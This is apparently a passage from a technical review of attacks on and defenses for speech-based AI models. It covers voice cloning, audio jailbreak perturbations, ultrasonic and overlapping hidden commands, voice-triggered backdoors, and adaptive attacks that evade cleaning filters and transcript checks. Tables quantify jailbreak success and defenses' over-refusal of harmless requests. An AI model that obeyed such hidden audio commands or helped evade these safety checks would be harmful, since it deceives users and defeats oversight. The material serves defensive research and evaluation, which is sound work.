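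Some open models are designed to copy voices. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) presents a speech-to-speech model that copies a person's voice from a few seconds of speech and uses it throughout a live conversation. The paper reports a speaker similarity about 11% above its human baseline. A fraudster could use such a model to answer a victim's questions in a stolen voice. A cascade with a voice-cloning synthesizer could do this too, so the integrated model's main advantage is a shorter delay.

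### What a transcript of the answer leaves out

In 2024, OpenAI scored only the text of GPT-4o's answers, except in tests of the sound itself, such as those for voice cloning. By that measure, 93% of the model's spoken answers were not unsafe, compared with 95% of its written ones. OpenAI acknowledged that the text would not show background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice.

An evaluator could check the model's own text stream or a recognizer's transcript of the finished speech, and the two checks would reveal different faults.

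| Fault in the spoken answer | Model's text stream | Transcript of the speech | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long silences | Looks normal | Looks normal | The length of the recording |
| Words that differ from the text | Looks normal | Shows most of them | Comparing the two texts |
| The user's voice | Looks normal | Looks normal | Comparing the voices |
| A threatening tone | Looks normal | Looks normal | A listener, or a model that judges sound |

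Evidence on tone is the weakest. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech from GPT-4o because speech may be more evocative than the same words in writing, and some testers worried that false claims would be more persuasive in an emotional voice. But OpenAI's filter for such speech checked a transcript of the user's request, so it could not detect the tone of the answer.

OpenAI also measured how GPT-4o's voice affected the political opinions of more than 3,800 people. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with people. The experiment compared a 2024 model with humans, not emotional delivery with flat delivery, so it provides little evidence about harm from tone.

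Li, Chen and colleagues score how the model's answers sound. A classifier estimates the emotion in the voice, and the score is the probability it assigns to an emotion that human annotators considered suitable. This tests empathy and could catch a cheerful reply to somebody in distress, but it does not test for threats or manipulation. Chen and colleagues' work on hateful speech from synthesizers scored the content of the words. No published study appears to have measured how often dialogue models make harmless words harmful through tone, or whether an attacker can cause this.

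### Audio models as judges

People cannot listen to every answer a service gives to check for such faults, but a model that takes in speech could. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) tested how well such models judge the safety of spoken dialogues. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time in 100 safe synthetic dialogues to make it unsafe, at five levels of severity, and a synthesizer spoke the new turn. The judges scored the resulting 24,000 unsafe dialogues from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

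The main measure, which the researchers call sensitivity, is

sensitivity = smallest average drop in the safety score, compared with the safe dialogues, at any of the five levels

A judge that scores safe dialogues at 0.9 on average and the hardest-to-detect level at 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.2. A negative value means the judge rated at least one unsafe level as safer than the safe dialogues.

In the main evaluation, the best judge was Llama, a text model, with a sensitivity of 0.457 on perfect transcripts. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 on transcripts from Whisper's large version, although Whisper got less than 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a dialogue's harm often depends on a few words, so a few errors can remove the evidence of harm. A low word error rate therefore does not guarantee that a transcript is good enough for a safety check.

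Giving the models sound alone did not solve the problem. MERaLiON had the best result from sound alone, 0.229, which is lower than Llama's result with Whisper's transcripts. The researchers also compared six audio models with each kind of input.

| Judge | Sensitivity, perfect transcript | Sensitivity, sound | Sensitivity, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERaLiON-2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
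| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.11 |

Adding sound to the transcript did not clearly improve any judge's sensitivity. Qwen2.5-Omni gained the most, but its margins of error overlap. The individual figures are uncertain, because Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2-Audio scored far higher in the main evaluation (0.28 and 0.23 with both sound and transcript) than they did here. Rewording the judge's instructions changed sensitivity by up to 0.4.

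People did much better on a sample of 160 dialogues. Five raters recognized 97% of the unsafe ones on average, and 90% of those at the mildest level, but also flagged 15% of the safe ones.

Ivry and Watanabe tested whether the judges use more than the words by reversing short stretches of the sound, which made the words unintelligible but kept the rhythm and loudness. Some effects on the scores remained, so the judges respond to how people speak. But these effects were small, and none clearly improved the judging.

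The benchmark cannot show whether audio models used as judges would detect harm that is absent from a transcript, because its unsafe turns all contain unsafe words. A suitable test would use harmless words in a threatening voice, or an answer that switches to the user's voice halfway through. It should also include attacks on the audio judge, since the judge is itself an integrated speech model. Chen and colleagues used a perturbation to hide harmful speech from a Whisper-based check, and nobody appears to have tried the same on an audio judge.

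## Defenses and what they cost

A provider can try to stop an attack by cleaning the incoming audio, screening it with a second model or changing the model that answers. Its last chance is to check the finished answer. These defenses can slow the answer down or make the model refuse harmless requests.

### Cleaning the sound

A small disturbance to the recording can break many perturbations. For example, faint added noise stopped most of Peri and colleagues' jailbreaks.

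Researchers have tried many such steps on speech recognizers. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists compression, smoothing, lower sampling rates and quantization, which rounds each sample to a coarser scale. It also lists AudioPure, which purifies recordings with a diffusion model. On one recognizer, diffusion purification undid most of the damage from Zhang and colleagues' attack on speech tokenizers.

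Other methods look for signs of tampering. *WaveGuard* (2021) applies a transformation g to the recording x and compares

transcript of x with transcript of g(x)

One defense transcribes a recording before and after transforming the audio, then compares the transcripts. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same words both times, but a perturbation that depends on exact sample values may stop working after the transformation. A similar method transcribes part of a recording separately and compares the result with the full transcript. MVP-EARS, another method in the survey, compares transcripts from several recognizers.

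These comparisons do not apply directly to an integrated model, which may produce no transcript. An operator could compare two answers instead, but two good answers can differ in wording, and generating both takes about twice the computation.

### Attackers who know the defense

In an adaptive evaluation, an attacker who knows about a cleaning step g includes it in the search:

minimize loss(g(x + δ), desired output)

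The resulting perturbation still works after cleaning. If g has no useful gradient, as with some kinds of compression, the attacker uses a smooth approximation instead.

Simple audio cleaning often fails against adaptive attacks. According to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), MP3 compression and quantization were both weak against such attacks on recognizers. Compression may still make an attack easier to hear, because a perturbation usually has to be louder to survive it.

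Newer evidence comes from images. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded 82.5% to 93% of the time despite JPEG compression and at least 97% of the time despite blurring. The attacker had already planted a backdoor in the model, so these figures are only a rough guide to attacks on speech.

*WaveGuard* reports that some audio transformations withstood an attacker with complete knowledge of the defense. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing* counts noise-based smoothing and adversarial training among the few kinds of defense that have lasted in research on adversarial attacks generally.

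Randomized smoothing adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the input. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021), resisting a step-by-step attack required σ to be about ten times the largest change the attacker could make to any sample.

Cheng and colleagues' endless-answer attack changes each sample by at most 0.0001, so this rule gives a σ of 0.001. If the speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, that noise is about 40 dB quieter than the speech. Ziv and colleagues' attack on Qwen2-Audio's encoder changes samples by up to 0.02, which gives a σ of 0.2, or noise about twice as strong as the speech. Noise that strong also damaged speaker recognition on clean recordings. The rule may not hold for integrated models, but it suggests that smoothing harms performance only slightly when the attack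 is faint and far too much when it is loud.

### Separating the speakers

Liu and colleagues designed a defense against their own attacks that use overlapping speech, and it does not need a stored sample of the user's voice. A separation model splits the recording into the dominant voice and a second track. If the second track is loud enough to matter, the system compares the speaker embeddings of the two. A recognizer then transcribes the second track, so that laughter and short interjections do not count as commands. The system blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words.

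The average attack success rate across the ten disguises fell from 49% to 14%. For high-frequency commands it fell from 71% to 2%, but DolphinAttack-style ultrasonic commands still succeeded 34% of the time and foreign-language commands 29%. Two defensive prompts, tested on one agent, qwen3-omni-flash, helped less because a prompt cannot remove the attacker's voice from the audio.

Liu and colleagues measured false alarms by mixing 200 harmless instructions per setting with recorded background noise. The system wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of instructions at a station, in traffic, on a bus and in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room where several people were talking. A meeting assistant would therefore have the most false alarms, even though a hidden command from another participant is a realistic threat there. They suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful commands,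 but acknowledge that this makes the assistant less convenient.

The defense is also less reliable when the attacker replays the user's voice or clones it well, because both tracks then seem to come from the same person.

### Guard models that listen first

A guard model screens recordings to determine whether the main model should answer them. In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built one on the encoder of Whisper-small. Their guard averages the encoder's vectors over the whole recording, and a small network converts the average into a probability that the speech is malicious.

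In the developers' test, VoiceSHIELD missed seven of 300 malicious clips and flagged one of 647 harmless ones. Four of the missed clips had substantial background noise. Voice actors recorded all the clips in English in a studio, and the harmless ones were requests such as setting a timer. Ranjan and colleagues warn that VoiceSHIELD will not work reliably in other languages, and they have not measured how well it works over telephone lines or in echoing rooms.

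The design may also miss hidden instructions in long recordings. VoiceSHIELD truncates its input to 30 seconds, so an operator would have to split longer recordings. Averaging also dilutes short instructions, since two seconds of speech make up a fifteenth of a 30-second average.

Feng and colleagues tested VoiceSHIELD on ten open models and compared it with a defensive prompt, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. The table gives percentages averaged over the models. In the last two attacks, the attacker gets 20 tries per request.

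| Request | No defense | VoiceSHIELD | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no jailbreak | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Text-style jailbreak, read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Varied voices and languages | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Sound edits | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Average harmful answers | 24.5 | 16.5 | 6.4 |
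| Harmless requests refused | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

VoiceSHIELD stopped nearly all the text-style jailbreaks but had almost no effect on the attack with varied voices and languages. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the variety of voices. Language is another likely reason, because most of the recordings for that attack were not in English.

The prompt prevented more harmful answers than the guard did, but it also caused more refusals of harmless requests. For each percentage point drop in the average rate of harmful answers, unnecessary refusals rose by similar amounts, 1.7 points with the guard and 1.6 with the prompt.

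Adding the guard to the ten models raised refusals of harmless requests by 13.6 percentage points, far more than the 0.15% false alarm rate in its developers' test. Even without a defense, the models refused 17.1% of these requests, which suggests that the requests were more sensitive than everyday ones. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

Feng and colleagues also took 200 requests, half of them harmless, and counted those that every one of the ten models answered. The count was 23 without a defense, 14 with the guard and only two with the prompt.

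The guard added 0.136 seconds of delay. For requests that every model answered, the total time rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds. With the prompt, the total time was 4.5 seconds, but this figure comes from only two requests, which had shorter answers.

Larger guards can have other faults. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as guards, some built for the task and others general models instructed to judge safety. The table shows the audio results for seven of them, as percentages. "Suggestive wording" means harmless audio with a typed instruction that resembles those used in jailbreaks, such as a request to answer the question in the recording.

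| Guard | Spoken jailbreaks caught | Ordinary spoken requests flagged | Suggestive wording flagged | Silence flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 70 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 60 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 81 | 37 | 47 | 2 |
| MultiGuard | 100 | 2 | 59 | 84 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 26 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, trained as a guard | 73 | 1 | 14 | 96 |
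| Average of all 15 | 60 | 12 | 29 | 23 |

MultiGuard flagged every spoken jailbreak, but it also flagged 84% of silent recordings, so its score is poor evidence that its flags depended on what was said. Training MiniCPM-o as a guard nearly tripled the share of jailbreaks it flagged, but also made it flag almost all silent recordings. A test with only harmful recordings would not have revealed either model's false alarms.

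### Training on attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to respond correctly to altered recordings. Training a speech recognizer this way from scratch is hard, so *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition* (2022) starts with a normally trained recognizer and fine-tunes it on attacks.

Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, applied the idea to two models that answer spoken questions in text. They alternated between two kinds of pass through the data. In the first, they computed perturbations that pushed the current model toward agreeing to harmful requests, then trained it to refuse the perturbed recordings. In the second, they trained it to answer harmless questions. The training used about four hours of harmful speech and up to 150 hours of harmless speech.

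They then attacked the finished models with full access to the weights. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to 66 harmful questions for each model when trained on its best mixture of data.

| Training | Smaller model, attacked | Larger model, attacked | Larger model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 4.5 | 12.1 | 59.1 |
| Ordinary safety training | 7.6 | 48.5 | 97.0 |
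| Adversarial training | 33.3 | 71.2 | 100.0 |

The researchers computed the attacks on the defended models, which gives stronger evidence than a test with old perturbations would. The gain is probably real, but the reported safety rates are too high because the automatic judge flagged only 65% of the answers that people considered unsafe. If it missed the same share here and raised no false alarms, the larger model's safety rate under attack would be about 56%, compared with 21% after ordinary safety training.

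The result also depended on the amount of harmless speech. With 25 hours instead of 150, the larger model answered safely only 18.2% of the time, far less often than after ordinary safety training. The smaller model did best with 50 hours.

Alexos and colleagues do not report how often the models refused harmless questions, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown. Other kinds of training, such as PALS and ROSETok, require less computation. PALS, which is for full-duplex models, uses noise instead of computed attacks, and ROSETok hardens only the tokenizer.

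### Reading and changing activations

A provider can also intervene while the model processes a recording. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, start from the hypothesis that perturbations work through a small number of sensitive neurons. They measure how much a perturbation changes each neuron's activity:

sensitivity = average over positions of |activity with the perturbation − activity without it|

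One version of the defense selects the most sensitive neurons, between 0.1% and 20% of the total, and replaces their activity with the values from a clean recording. A real service has no clean copy of an attacker's recording, so it would have to use a denoised copy. A second version adds a constant to the selected neurons' activity, and a third switches the neurons off.

Without defenses, perturbations made Qwen2-Audio give harmful answers to 79% of the questions and LLaMA-Omni to 92%. Djanibekov and colleagues report that their defenses improve robustness by up to 99%, with no retraining and a negligible effect on usefulness. That improvement is not guaranteed, because an attacker who knows about the defenses could account for the noise removal and the replaced neurons when searching for perturbations.

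The AEGIS guard, from September 2026, is unrelated to the voice-agent testing framework of the same name. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined six models that jailbreaks had led to give harmful answers. A simple classifier could distinguish the harmful requests from harmless ones using the hidden states in the middle and later layers, even though the probability of a refusal stayed near zero. The researchers conclude that the models retain information about the risk but do not use it.

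AEGIS adds a small network, the gate, which reads a middle layer and outputs a risk score g between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough, small trained matrices A and B adjust the later layers:

new state = old state + α × g × B(A(old state))

The software increases α until the model shows signs of refusing. On three jailbreak benchmarks, AEGIS reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%. The rate was 2.6% when the training data excluded the benchmark being tested.

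The refusal rate for harmless requests rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points, which the researchers call marginal. However, the models already refused about 17% of these requests, so the number of refusals grew by more than a third. For Voxtral Small, the rate rose from 3.2% to 10.9%. The gate limits the increase; without it, Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate rose by 21.9 points instead of 5.3.

The table compares several defenses on Qwen2-Audio. The middle columns give the percentage of unsafe answers on each benchmark. For AEGIS, the training data excluded the benchmark being tested.

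| Defense | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Change in refusals of harmless requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| Whisper before the model | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

ALMGuard adds a sound meant to trigger the model's own safety behavior, and SARSteer pushes the hidden states toward refusal. The defensive prompt made Qwen2-Audio less safe on JALMBench, although a similar prompt helped in Feng and colleagues' tests. Those tests covered ten other models, so a provider should test a prompt on its own model.

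AEGIS has the best results in its developers' own comparison, but they did not test an adaptive attacker. Someone with access to the weights could search for a perturbation that produces a harmful answer and keeps the risk score low. The harmless test requests were single prompts read by synthetic voices, whereas SACRED-Bench contains conversations between several speakers, so the results do not show how often AEGIS would refuse a harmless conversation. AEGIS also needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed service cannot add it themselves.

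### Restoring the transcript

An operator can restore part of a cascade's oversight by running a speech recognizer alongside the integrated model and filtering the transcript. In a related test from Liao and colleagues' comparison, Whisper-large-v3 processed each recording before Qwen2-Audio answered. This nearly eliminated unsafe answers to the multi-speaker conversations in SACRED-Bench and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 1.4 points.

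On JALMBench, however, it raised the rate of unsafe answers from 16.7% to 31.1%. The benchmark's recordings include multilingual and disguised requests, and Whisper may have made some of them easier for the model to understand. Liao and colleagues do not mention filtering the transcript, so adding a filter might give better results. The table gives the likely effect of a text filter on attacks from earlier sections, assuming the recognizer works correctly.

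| Attack | What the transcript would show | Would a text filter stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a faint perturbation | The harmful request | Usually |
| Harmful request in a panicked voice | The harmful request | Usually |
| Harmful request inside a story | The story | Sometimes |
| Computed sound with no spoken request | Few or no meaningful words | Only if it blocks unclear sound |
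| Ordinary recording altered to trigger a tool call | The original, harmless words | No |
| Ultrasonic command to share a location | The command, but not who gave it | Probably not |
| Backdoor triggered by one person's voice | Ordinary words | No |

A transcript would help most with jailbreaks in which the harmful words are still audible. It would help much less with prompt injection, because an operator would notice an unexpected command only by comparing it with what the user wanted.

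An attacker who knows about the checkpoint could search for a sound that affects the model and also misleads the recognizer. Chen and colleagues have hidden harmful synthetic speech from a Whisper-based check. Using a recognizer unrelated to the model's encoder should make this harder, because audio made to force a transcript from one recognizer transfers poorly to others. Whisper is therefore a questionable choice for checking Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder derives from it.

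The checkpoint also adds delay. Ranjan and colleagues estimate that transcribing a request and checking the text takes 250 to 320 milliseconds, compared with 90 to 120 for VoiceSHIELD on a mid-range graphics card. However, the transcription time in that estimate matches what they measured on a faster card. On the mid-range card, VoiceSHIELD took 280 to 350 milliseconds when it also produced a transcript, and a text check would add another 50 to 100.

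A delay of 330 to 450 milliseconds matters little if the model takes several seconds to answer. In live conversation, where people reply within a few hundred milliseconds, it could double the pause. A full-duplex model like Moshi would generate four or five frames of sound during the delay. An operator could let the model speak while the recognizer works and hold back only the model's tool calls. The user might then hear the start of a harmful answer, but the assistant could not send an email or transfer money until the check was complete.
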